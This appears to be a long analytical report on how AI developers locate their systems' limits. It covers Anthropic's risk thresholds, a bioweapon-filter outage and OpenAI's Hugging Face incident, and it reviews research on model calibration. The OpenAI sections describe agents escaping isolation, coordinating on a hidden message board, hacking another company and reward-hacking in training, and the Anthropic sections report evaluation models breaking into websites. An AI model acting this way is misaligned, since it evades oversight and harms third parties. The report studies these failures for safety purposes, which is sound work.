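METR also doubted that people can judge AI's effect on their own work, citing its first programmer trial, in which the programmers overrated AI. If Anthropic's staff shared that tendency, they would have been too ready to say the model could replace a researcher, which would make their "unlikely" more convincing. But they were answering a different question, about what the model could do with tools nobody had built yet. The trial is a reason to distrust their answers, but it doesn't show whether they overrated or underrated the model.

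Anthropic had chosen some people who weren't heavy users of its models, because heavy users may have jobs that are unusually easy to automate. It acknowledged that people who have hardly used a model can't judge it well. It also hadn't decided in advance how many positive answers would change its mind, though it expected "many" for a model at the threshold. Five of the 16 initial answers (31%) were positive, which some people would call many.

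METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Much of this evidence appeared after the release, so Anthropic couldn't have used it in its decision. METR added that a model might be dangerous without completely replacing researchers, because progress could become much faster if AI did all the engineering and experiments while people chose the direction.

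Anthropic acknowledged that its case was "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected that models in the near future could well cross the threshold. For a model that did, its policy required a security standard, which Opus 4.6 already met, and a written explanation of how the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. Anthropic decided to write that explanation anyway, so if the survey had given the wrong answer, little of what the policy required would have been missing.

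### What Anthropic thought by August

Six months later Anthropic was using stronger models, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased one it called Model 2. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its analysis that models "might have stronger covert capabilities than we believe".

By then Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its main software. Anthropic estimated that this made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). In the February survey, the typical respondent had estimated that the older Opus 4.6 doubled their productivity. Both estimates could be right, because a company's research can't go twice as fast if its staff still have to wait for experiments or decisions. Or the staff may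 have overestimated their gains, as METR's programmers did.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) gives three models' scores on a measure of how well they could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Since Mythos 5 scored lower than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, a difference of a few points may not mean much.

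Outside reviewers were less sure than in the spring that Anthropic's models were below the company's early-warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed that threshold already.

Even a private version of the report and a great deal of other unpublished data didn't settle the matter for METR. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that much of the most important evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Readers can't easily form their own view, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it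 wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster.

### When the threshold moves

Whether a developer is right that its system can't do something also depends on where it sets the threshold, and Anthropic has changed some of its thresholds. One of its thresholds for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. The Next Web reports that this threshold now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says that its models don't meet the new threshold but may give such people significant help, so they may have met the old one.

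Anthropic had made a similar change earlier, in a trial of how well its models could help experts plan difficult laboratory work with a virus. Graders counted critical errors in the experts' plans. In earlier rounds, Anthropic had treated an average below 4.5 errors as an important warning, but by February it had lowered that threshold to 1.8. Experts using the previous model, Opus 4.5, had averaged 5.6 errors, so the change widened that model's margin from 1.1 errors to 3.8.

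Anthropic argued, after consulting experts, that the lower figure better reflected the obstacles people would meet in practice. Anthropic may well be right. But if a developer moves a threshold after seeing how close its models are to it, outsiders should be less reassured that the models fall below it. thezvi expects AI companies to change or ignore a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and thinks they should need much stronger reasons to do so.

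The same trial shows how small differences in test conditions can hide an improvement. Experts using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, more than the Opus 4.5 group, but they had only three days to write their plans, while the Opus 4.5 group had four. A developer that compared only the averages might conclude that the new model was less able, when the experts may have run out of time.

### Filters that were off for eleven months

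In August Anthropic also revised a rating it had given in February. The Next Web attributes the change to a failure in the filters that were supposed to stop Anthropic's more capable models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. Anthropic had used the filters since May 2025, but until April 2026 they didn't run on the platforms where outside contractors rated and tested its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for Anthropic's own staff had turned off both the filters and the records that would have revealed the problem.

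Anthropic then had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything people had written on the platforms during that period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from safety testing, which left 62. Staff read all 62 and a random sample of 30 from the safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Sonnet 5 could have missed some cases, but the result makes widespread misuse unlikely.

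In this case Anthropic hadn't underrated its models, since it judged them dangerous enough to need filters, but it overrated the filters. For eleven months it didn't know that they were off for 50,000 people. This is a problem for the simple version of the argument about missing safeguards, because Anthropic knew about the danger and had built a specific safeguard against it. The February report hadn't considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk.

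Anthropic now rates the risk that its models posed in February as "low" instead of "very low". It also said that the discovery made it think similar undiscovered problems were more likely. That suspicion is enough to justify general safeguards. In April an outside tip had already led the company to another fault on the same platforms. A few contractors had used that fault to reach models outside their assigned work.

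Anthropic made a second change to its ratings in August. It raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models (models that act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic cited recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. According to thezvi, models in one of Anthropic's own evaluations had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and broke into real websites in three cases. Anthropic found this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

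According to The Next Web, Anthropic raised the rating because it had become less certain, although it thought its detailed arguments probably still supported "very low". That seems reasonable, because a company that has just discovered it missed something for months should trust its other conclusions a little less, even if it can't find a mistake in them.

Anthropic also had Mythos 5 review the draft, with access to internal documents and messages. The model's review called the draft candid overall, but criticised one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also revealed that senior staff had disagreed about raising the rating. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but said it hadn't had time to address them in more detail. Mythos 5 is one of the models whose risks the report assesses, so its praise is weaker evidence than its criticism.

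### Is AI speeding up Google DeepMind?

Other developers also have trouble working out how much their models contribute to AI research. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI was writing most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind's internal index of its models' abilities rose at a steady rate, though Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend. The company attributed that score to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

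Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both statements can be true, because AI may be keeping progress steady that would otherwise have slowed down. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and each point on its index takes the work of ten of them for a year. It gains ten points in the first year. In the second year the easy ideas have gone, and each point takes the work of 15 researchers. Without AI the laboratory would gain

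$$\frac{100}{15} \approx 6.7$$

points. If AI makes each researcher 1.5 times as productive, it gains

$$\frac{100 \times 1.5}{15} = 10$$

points, the same as in the first year. The index shows no speed-up, yet AI is responsible for a third of the second year's progress. Someone who looked only at the trend would conclude that AI wasn't helping.

The statements are harder to reconcile if Kavukcuoglu's "recent gains" included Gemini 4 Argon. In October the company had attributed that model's unusually high score to computing power and investment, giving AI little credit. Perhaps AI's contribution grew during the autumn, or the company changed its mind after looking more closely. The statements also had different purposes. A company assessing its own risks may want to show that nothing alarming is happening, while an executive giving an interview may want to show that the company is moving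 fast.

DeepMind could learn more by comparing research done with and without AI, for instance by giving AI tools to some teams and not others. People who depend on AI may refuse to take part in such a trial, as METR found with its programmers. Without that comparison, it is hard to conclude from a steady index that AI isn't contributing to research, or from an executive's impression that it is.

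### A forecast that soon looked too low

Independent forecasters, who have no product to release, can also underrate AI models, so a developer's low estimate need not come from a wish to release its model. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, published forecasts for 2026 on 14 January. One was for METR's *time horizon*, the length of software task that a model completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

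The best model at that point, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. From 2019 to 2025, the best models' time horizon had doubled slightly less than twice a year, which implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because progress might have sped up, Cotra guessed 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 the next month, and METR put its time horizon at about 12 hours. That was one doubling short of Cotra's forecast for the end of the year, with ten months left. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published on 5 March, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the time horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

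However, the measurement was very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end would make Opus 4.6 hardly better than its predecessor, while the high end would put it already far beyond what Cotra expected for December. METR's test was running out of hard tasks, as Anthropic's had. It included only 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

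In November METR reported that public models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours from a new, harder set. That is slightly above Cotra's January forecast and far below the revised one. The comparison is loose because the same models might have scored much higher on the old set. Still, the January forecast may have been closer than the revised one. Cotra had good reason to think the January forecast was too low, but may have overcorrected after one surprising and imprecise result.

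The episode shows that a careful outsider with no financial reason to play down AI's progress can make a forecast that is out of date within two months. It is weaker evidence that outsiders generally underrate AI. A developer can test a new model before anyone else, which Cotra could not, but it has the same problem once the model can solve nearly everything in the test.

Cotra also pointed out that a single model's time horizon may understate what many agents can do together. Teams usually divide a year-long software project into shorter tasks for different members. Agents that can each do a few weeks' work might therefore complete much larger projects if they can divide the work and keep good records. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, because team members also need to understand the project as a whole, but thought it might work for a surprisingly large class of projects.

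### What OpenAI knew before the July break-in

OpenAI ran the tests that led to the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 to find out how well several of its models could hack. It gave them a very difficult set of tasks, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It believed it had isolated the agents from the internet, and from one another where their tasks didn't call for teamwork. But agents exchanged messages on an improvised message board and got out to the internet.

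OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) describes what the company knew at each stage. Sabin's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds the 27 June alert from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents going online without permission | Its observations did not lead to an effective response |
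| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to agents using the message board | On-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue |
| 5 July | The security team investigated after the agents' activity had put an internal service out of action | It repaired and rebuilt the service, and the evaluations resumed |
| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI began stopping the evaluation and investigated more widely |

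The agents began breaking into Hugging Face's systems around 11 July, after the evaluations had resumed. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover its own part in the intrusion on 20 July, which it disclosed publicly the next day.

The people leading the response on 5 July knew that agents had disrupted a service, but they didn't know about the message board, which others in the company had seen in late May and again on 27 June. As at NASA before the *Challenger* launch, the people making the decision lacked information that others had. If the July team had known about the board, they might have asked why supposedly separate agents were cooperating, instead of mainly repairing the service.

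OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing how this had happened. It is writing clearer rules about when staff must report a concern to someone more senior, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve its restart. Presumably the old rules were unclear, and the team that noticed the agents in May may not have known whom to tell. Or it may have thought the problem was minor, since models often look for shortcuts in tests.

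California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs". On 27 June staff saw a sign and decided that it didn't justify stopping the test, which looks like a mistake of judgement. On 5 July the leaders of the response lacked information that their colleagues had, which looks like a failure to communicate. The company therefore needed to improve more than its detection of signs.

### Ability, disposition or organisation?

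OpenAI may have misjudged what its models could do, what they were inclined to do, or how well its own organisation would respond.

OpenAI underrated its agents' ability in at least one respect. It had tested the isolation and considered it adequate, but the agents got past it using previously unknown flaws. OpenAI was also testing the agents mostly as individuals, and they could do far more by sharing discoveries than any one of them could alone. The scores would not have revealed this. Before the incident, 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. These tasks would have been scored as failures even while the agents working on them were breaking into another company.

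But OpenAI knew it was testing models that were good at hacking. Being able to break into a company doesn't explain why the agents did it, and OpenAI puts much of the blame on their *disposition*, meaning what they tended to do with their abilities. It identifies four patterns: the agents cheated to get better scores, kept trying when a task seemed impossible, communicated without permission, and adopted goals from one another. Some agents recognised that the others were doing wrong and refused to join in.

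Training may have strengthened these habits. During a training run that contributed to the main model involved, agents increasingly looked for ways around the rules, and some received rewards for results they got that way. Sabin describes an agent that was supposed to recreate a program but copied the original instead and received a reward for succeeding. A developer that looked only at whether agents completed their tasks would have thought the training was going well.

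The way OpenAI's models behave in public products could also have misled the company. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks the systems around it. A model could be more than 100 times less likely to do so with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software than in the conditions of the evaluation. So months of good behaviour from a public chatbot would have been a poor guide to what a similar model would do in an evaluation with fewer safeguards. OpenAI did not have this measurement when it decided which safeguards the evaluation needed.

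OpenAI's explanation also includes its own monitoring practices. It already had a system that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour, and used it on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI says the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

That estimate is probably too favourable, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitor before testing it on a reconstruction of the same incident. The estimate also suggests that better communication would have helped more than monitoring, since the monitor would have given OpenAI about a day's warning, while one of its teams had seen warning signs about six weeks before the breach.

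All three misjudgements probably contributed, since the agents had to be both able and inclined to get out, and OpenAI had to let the evaluation continue. The organisational failure has the clearest evidence, because OpenAI's own account shows that people saw the problem in time. It was also the easiest to correct before July, because nobody at OpenAI needed to know exactly how capable the agents were to conclude that agents meant to be offline shouldn't be on the internet.

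OpenAI's staff were dealing with a great many test runs, and the few that mattered are easier to pick out now that the outcome is known. The company's documents differ slightly on how much to blame the staff. Its technical report, as Sabin quotes it, says that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its shorter public account, published the same day, says that they "should have".

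For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, staff let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, that would not be a sufficient reason to continue if someone had classed the alert as one of the most severe.

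## Whether limits can be located well enough to place safeguards

Developers and deployers can protect people from a system's limits without knowing exactly where those limits are. They have located a limit *well enough* when, with a safeguard in place, finding it more precisely would prevent too little of the remaining harm to be worth the effort. That depends on how bad the errors are and how burdensome the safeguard is, so the same rough knowledge may be enough for film recommendations but not for drug doses.

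### What a rough location is worth

In the earlier example, an employer's software decides 10,000 job applications and gets 480 wrong: 300 of the 1,000 from people who trained abroad and 180 of the other 9,000. Suppose the employer has no record of where applicants trained, so it buys a detector that flags unusual certificates. The detector catches 80% of the applications from people who trained abroad and wrongly flags 10% of the others, whether or not the software decided them correctly. Reviewers correct every error they see.

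The detector flags 800 unusual applications and 900 ordinary ones, so the reviewers find

$$800 \times 0.30 + 900 \times 0.02 = 258$$

errors and leave 222.

| What the staff review | Reviews | Errors found | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random sample | 1,700 | 82 | 398 |
| Everything the detector flags | 1,700 | 258 | 222 |
| Exactly the unusual applications | 1,000 | 300 | 180 |

More than half of the detector's flags are false alarms, but using it to choose which 1,700 items to review finds three times as many errors as choosing them at random.

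Whether 222 remaining errors is good enough depends on how much harm each one does. If a review costs $20, finding an error costs about $417 with random checking, $132 with the detector and $67 with exact knowledge. The detector is therefore worth using if a wrong decision does $200 worth of harm, but not if it does $100. Also reviewing the unflagged applications would cost about $750 for each additional error found. An employer that counts only its own losses will stop reviewing sooner than one that also counts the losses of the people it wrongly rejects.

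The weakest assumption is that the detector flags right and wrong decisions equally often. It may flag strange layouts, while the software mostly fails on foreign certificates that look ordinary but use a reversed marking scale. If the detector catches 80% of the unusual applications overall but only half of the ones the software got wrong, reviewers will find 168 errors and 312 will remain.

The area under the curve, which the Michigan researchers used to test the sepsis alarm, allows a comparison with real methods. Here it is the chance that a wrong decision gets a stronger warning than a right one, counting ties as half. The employer's detector flags 53.8% of the wrong decisions and leaves 84.9% of the right ones alone, so its area is

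$$\frac{0.538 + 0.849}{2} \approx 0.69$$

A fairly modest 0.69 was enough to remove over half the errors by reviewing 17% of the applications.

### Asking the model how sure it is

Often the easiest way to detect a system's limits is to use the system itself. A deployer can ask a model to state its confidence with each answer, and have it abstain and hand the case to a person when that confidence is low.

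A model's confidence can be a poor guide to which answers need checking in two ways. It may be too high or too low overall, or it may be no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A deployer can correct the first problem using its records. If answers given with 90% confidence turn out right 70% of the time, it can read 90% as 70%. But if the model gives the same confidence for every answer, adjusting that number won't show the deployer which answers to check.

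In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, carry out 100 household tasks in a simulator, such as finding and eating some bread. The simulator sometimes made an action fail or made the model drop an object. After each action, the models reported whether it had brought the task closer to completion and how confident they were.

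The researchers then adjusted each model's confidence with a simple formula. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, this cut the calibration error of these reports to 0.03 percentage points by giving nearly every report the same confidence, equal to the model's overall accuracy. Similarly, the employer's personnel department assumed a 95.2% chance of a correct decision for every application. Gemini's original confidence had an area of only 0.53 on these reports, so it contained little information to preserve.

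Other models did better. When they reported which parts of the task they had completed, the area ranged from 0.63 for Gemini to 0.93 for GPT-6.1 Terra. But late in their tasks, all eight overestimated how much they had completed, by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points. In one run, the simulator knocked the bread out of the model's hand. The model treated its empty hand as evidence that it had eaten the bread and reported progress with 88% confidence, although the bread was on the floor in plain view.

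Models' overconfidence comes partly from the answer appearing to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that six models expressed up to 26% more confidence in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Their remedy, which takes almost no extra work, is to present the model's answer as though the user had written it and then ask the model how likely the answer is to be right.

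Rechecking low-confidence answers won't help much when a model has the rule wrong. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Perplexity and Meta AI on 60 cases in Indian contract law, asking for a verdict and a confidence score out of ten. ChatGPT was wrong with a confidence of nine or more in four cases, Perplexity in nine and Meta AI in 19. Ten of the cases involved a 2018 amendment and related changes to the law, and on these the three assistants got seven, six and five right, respectively. Meta AI often applied the old rule. Having a method seems to raise confidence in a wrong answer, as it does for people who forget that interest earns interest. The researchers acknowledge that telling the assistants to answer as a senior judge may have raised their confidence. Even so, a law firm that rechecked only low-confidence answers would have missed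 these errors.

Asking a model to describe its own limits may work even less well. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) asked models to write a multiple-choice question that they would probably get wrong. Nearly all wrote factual questions that they were clearly able to answer.

### Whether the weakest models overrate themselves most

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) reports that models do show this pattern, which would make their confidence least reliable where deployers most need it. Six models answered multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. Weaker models, such as Mistral and Phi-3, overestimated their scores more than GPT-4o did, and models overestimated more in rare languages such as COBOL and Prolog than in Python.

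The paper's supporting statistics are hard to interpret. Its main correlations treat overestimation as the gap between two measures of confidence, not between confidence and score, and this gap grows as performance improves. The paper also reports identical correlations and significance levels for the six models and the 37 languages, which can't be right with such different sample sizes. Its comparison of confidence with scores is better evidence for its main claim than these correlations.

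The statistical objections to the human effect apply here too, though luck is a smaller problem because researchers can average it out over thousands of questions. Noise plus bias remains a good explanation. Suppose a model states 80% confidence on every question, and gets 90% right in Python and 50% right in COBOL. Its stated confidence is 10 points too low in Python and 30 points too high in COBOL, although it has no more insight into its performance in one language than in the other. The paper leaves open the possibility that the effect is purely statistical.

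In one test in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models a person's sex and minimum age, then asked them to guess the age at death and estimate how likely the guess was to fall within a certain number of years of the truth. They compared these estimates with the real probabilities from American life tables, which removed luck from the scoring. The models were overconfident when the guess had to be within one year, with an average confidence of 34.2% against a true chance of 9.6%, and underconfident when it had to be within 20 years, with an average confidence of 80.5% against a true chance of 92.0%.

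Confidence rose by 46 points while the true chance rose by 82, so the models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people are. Michael and colleagues attribute most of this pattern to confidence being a noisy signal of accuracy. The models also tended to round their confidence to the nearest 5%, as people do.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did much better on this test. Their confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for other models. But *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment in which models allowed to reason at greater length became more overconfident as their accuracy fell. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that smaller models tend to be overconfident on every kind of task and larger ones mainly on difficult tasks.

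A model's stated confidence is likely to be most inflated on the tasks it does worst, whatever the cause. The cause matters less to deployers than to psychologists, who want to know whether incompetence itself keeps people from recognizing that they are incompetent.

### Agents that forecast their own success

An AI agent may work for hours before anyone sees the result, so a reliable early forecast of failure would be valuable. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 difficult programming tasks. They had a separate agent, built on the same model, estimate the chance of success before the work began and again after reading the finished code.

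| Model | Forecast after the work | Actual success | Area before | Area after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All the areas are below that of the employer's hypothetical detector, and some are close to what guessing would give. Oddly, the forecasts seem to have been better before the agents saw any code. With 100 tasks, chance could explain the difference for any one model, but the difference was in the same direction for all three. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code reassures the agents, which distracts them from how hard the task was.

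They then told the reviewing agents to look for bugs before giving a forecast. This roughly doubled the cost, to 52 cents a task, and reduced overconfidence. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered forecasts equally for good and bad code, so the developer could have done better by subtracting a fixed amount. For the other two models, it lowered forecasts more for bad code, which helps distinguish bad code from good, but this difference could be due to chance.

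Asking several models would not have solved the problem. In 87% of cases, all three models made the same forecast before the work began about whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared forecasts were right. The models may have made the same mistakes because they learned from similar, incomplete material.

Models can become more cautious after failing. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine programming contracts, chosen so that a model could complete about half. Each contract paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Claude Sonnet 3.5 soon learned to turn down about half and made a profit, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even.

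Sonnet 3.5 hadn't become better at distinguishing the contracts it could complete from those it couldn't. Turning down half of them at random would have earned nothing, so it must already have had some ability to distinguish them, and its overly optimistic forecasts had kept it from using that ability. Barkan and colleagues found that all the models made sensible decisions given their own forecasts, so the problem was that the forecasts were inaccurate.

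Training can improve them. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, used text games and a simulated online shop to train a small model that stated its confidence $c$ at every step. The model's reward included the term

$$1 - (c - Y)^2$$

where $Y$ is 1 if it eventually completed the task and 0 if it didn't. A model earns most by stating its true chance of success. If that chance is 30%, saying 30% earns 0.79 on average and saying 90% earns only 0.43.

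In one set of games, this cut the model's calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without making it play worse. On recorded attempts in all three settings, the area rose from about 0.5 to between 0.68 and 0.85. Part of that improvement is less impressive because long attempts tend to fail, and a predictor given only the number of steps the agent had taken and how much it had written scored between 0.79 and 0.86. With that information removed, the trained model still scored between 0.63 and 0.81.

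The model learned to recognise from the start which tasks it would fail, but had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. The first skill is more useful for placing safeguards, because a capability limit separates the kinds of task a model can do from those it can't. It is not yet known whether the method works as well for large models doing real jobs.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

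A system can also check each input before anyone relies on its answer. *Out-of-distribution detection* means recognising inputs unlike those used in training, such as X-rays from a new type of scanner. The developer has plenty of familiar examples to learn from, but unfamiliar inputs could be almost anything.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) proves that in some settings no method can learn to reliably detect inputs from outside a system's training distribution. One obstacle is that these inputs can overlap with familiar ones. If a system was trained on domestic certificates, for example, a detector that sees only the page can't pick out a foreign certificate that looks exactly like a domestic one. Fang and colleagues add that the conditions behind some of their theorems may not hold in practice.

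Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that some of the pessimistic results depend on a demanding standard, under which one fixed amount of data has to be enough for every version of the problem. If the amount can vary, OOD detection becomes learnable in several of the cases where it was impossible under that standard. This is of little use to a hospital that doesn't know how much data its own case needs.

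Many practical detectors have a more basic flaw, according to *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025). They check whether an input produces unusual activity inside the model or an unconfident answer, not whether the input is new. A model trained only on photographs of cats and dogs may process a photograph of a wolf much as it would a dog, and confidently label it "dog". More data of the same kind won't remove such errors.

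A system won't necessarily get an unfamiliar input wrong. The employer's software was right about 700 of the 1,000 unusual applications. Even a perfect detector of unusual applications would miss the 180 errors the software made on ordinary ones.

Before release, some weaknesses cannot be detected by any test that looks only at a model's answers. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) proves this with two hypothetical models that are identical except that one responds to an extra feature of the input. If that feature never appears in the test data, the models give the same answers, so they have the same accuracy and calibration. Once the feature appears in real use, one of them fails. For example, X-ray software might respond to a mark that only next year's scanners will print.

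The proof shows why a tester who can see only a model's outputs may need to look inside it, or at least keep monitoring it after release, but not how often real models have such weaknesses. Shakhovska and colleagues also built a monitor that makes a system abstain when conditions have changed too much, and it cut errors by 28%. Customers who use a model over the internet generally can't inspect its workings, so they depend on the developer or an auditor to do it.

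### Predicting failure from the task

Another approach is to compare a task's demands with the system's record. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, defined 18 scales for sources of difficulty in a question, including logical reasoning, knowledge of social science and length. They had a language model rate 16,108 test questions on every scale, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. A model that can handle logical reasoning only up to level 2 will probably fail a question at level 4, even if it is good at everything else.

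They then used the ratings, together with an estimate of how easy each answer was to guess, to predict which questions each of 15 models would get right. The area under the ROC curve averaged 0.84 on familiar kinds of question, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. Predictions based only on a model's average accuracy would score 0.5, because they give every question the same chance of being answered correctly.

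These figures are better than those of the agents that Kaddour and colleagues studied, although the tasks were too different for a direct comparison. The predictors have an advantage because they learn from thousands of a model's past successes and failures, a record that the model lacks when asked about itself. A deployer with good records should probably trust those records over the system's estimate of its own abilities.

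Accuracy dropped as the questions became less familiar, especially for the reasoning models. A hospital's daily work may differ from a benchmark more than benchmarks differ from one another, so the hospital should expect less than 0.75 until it has collected its own results. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the strongest answered many of the hardest questions correctly, so the results gave little information about where those models' limits lay.

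Israelsen and colleagues propose reporting five indicators of a robot's competence. They describe working methods for two: whether a plan is likely to produce a good enough outcome, and whether the robot's planning software can handle the task. A delivery robot can estimate the outcome by simulating its trip many times before leaving. But the simulation depends on the robot's model of the world, and checking that model is one of the three remaining indicators, for which they offer ideas but no finished method.

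Developers and deployers can often locate the limits for everyday errors well enough to place useful safeguards. An area of 0.69 was valuable to the employer, and predictors that learn from a system's record can do better. All these methods need failures that are common enough to learn from and harmless enough to collect. Neither condition holds when judging whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

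### Acting when nobody can rule a danger out

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without knowing whether the model had crossed one of the company's danger thresholds. Under its policy at the time, a model needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that it had not established that Opus 4 could do this but could not rule it out. It therefore adopted the protections as a "precautionary, provisional action".

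One test shows why Anthropic was unsure whether Opus 4 added significant risk. Groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days writing a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 without its usual safeguards scored 63%, or 2.53 times as high. Anthropic considered a ratio up to 2.8 acceptable and a ratio of 5 or more a significant additional risk.

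The result was below the lower threshold, but the groups were so small that a few participants could have changed it. If the internet group's true average were 20%, the ratio would be 3.15. Every participant also made mistakes that would have made the plan fail, so the model's help might have made no practical difference.

Other tests gave conflicting results. Opus 4 did better than experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than its predecessor and well short of the 27 that would have worried Anthropic. But biosecurity specialists who questioned the model for three days thought it substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon. A test of virology knowledge was no longer useful, because even the previous model had beaten the experts' average.

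*Activating AI Safety Level 3 protections* (Anthropic, 2025) announced the new protections, which covered misuse and theft. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) mentions a filter on the model's use and a limit on outgoing data, which makes it harder to steal a complete copy. Anthropic concentrated the filters on biological risks, so it had to know which danger it was guarding against, but it could do this without knowing that the model was dangerous.

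Such protections have drawbacks. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses will sometimes block a vaccine researcher's question. It also costs money to run on every conversation, including the vast majority that have nothing to do with biology.

The rule does not require strong protections for every model, because a developer can sometimes rule out a dangerous capability. Anthropic kept Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside Opus 4, under the weaker standard because people using it had scored only 1.70 times as high as the group that had only the internet. It also concluded that Opus 4 was far from the next threshold, which concerned help to state weapons programmes. The rule becomes harder to apply as models become too capable for the tests to show their limits. By the time of Opus 4.6, Anthropic was relying mainly on a staff survey for its claim about automated research.

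Critics also objected that a company can abandon its own safety commitments. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum from the day of the release, *anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, points out that such commitments were voluntary and that the United States had no binding rules for the most advanced models. Anthropic's later changes to its thresholds partly support this objection. But a voluntary filter still protects people while it is running. The failure on the contractors' platforms was a more immediate problem, because the filter wasn't running there and nobody knew.

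### How wide a buffer should be

A developer that waits until a test shows a dangerous ability may act too late, so it can set a warning line some distance below the dangerous level. Anthropic's ratios of 2.8 and 5 work this way. On two sets of virology tasks, Anthropic also treated scores below 50% as reassuring, scores above 80% as evidence of danger, and scores in between as a reason to test further. Opus 4 scored 83% on one set and 72% on the other when allowed up to five attempts.

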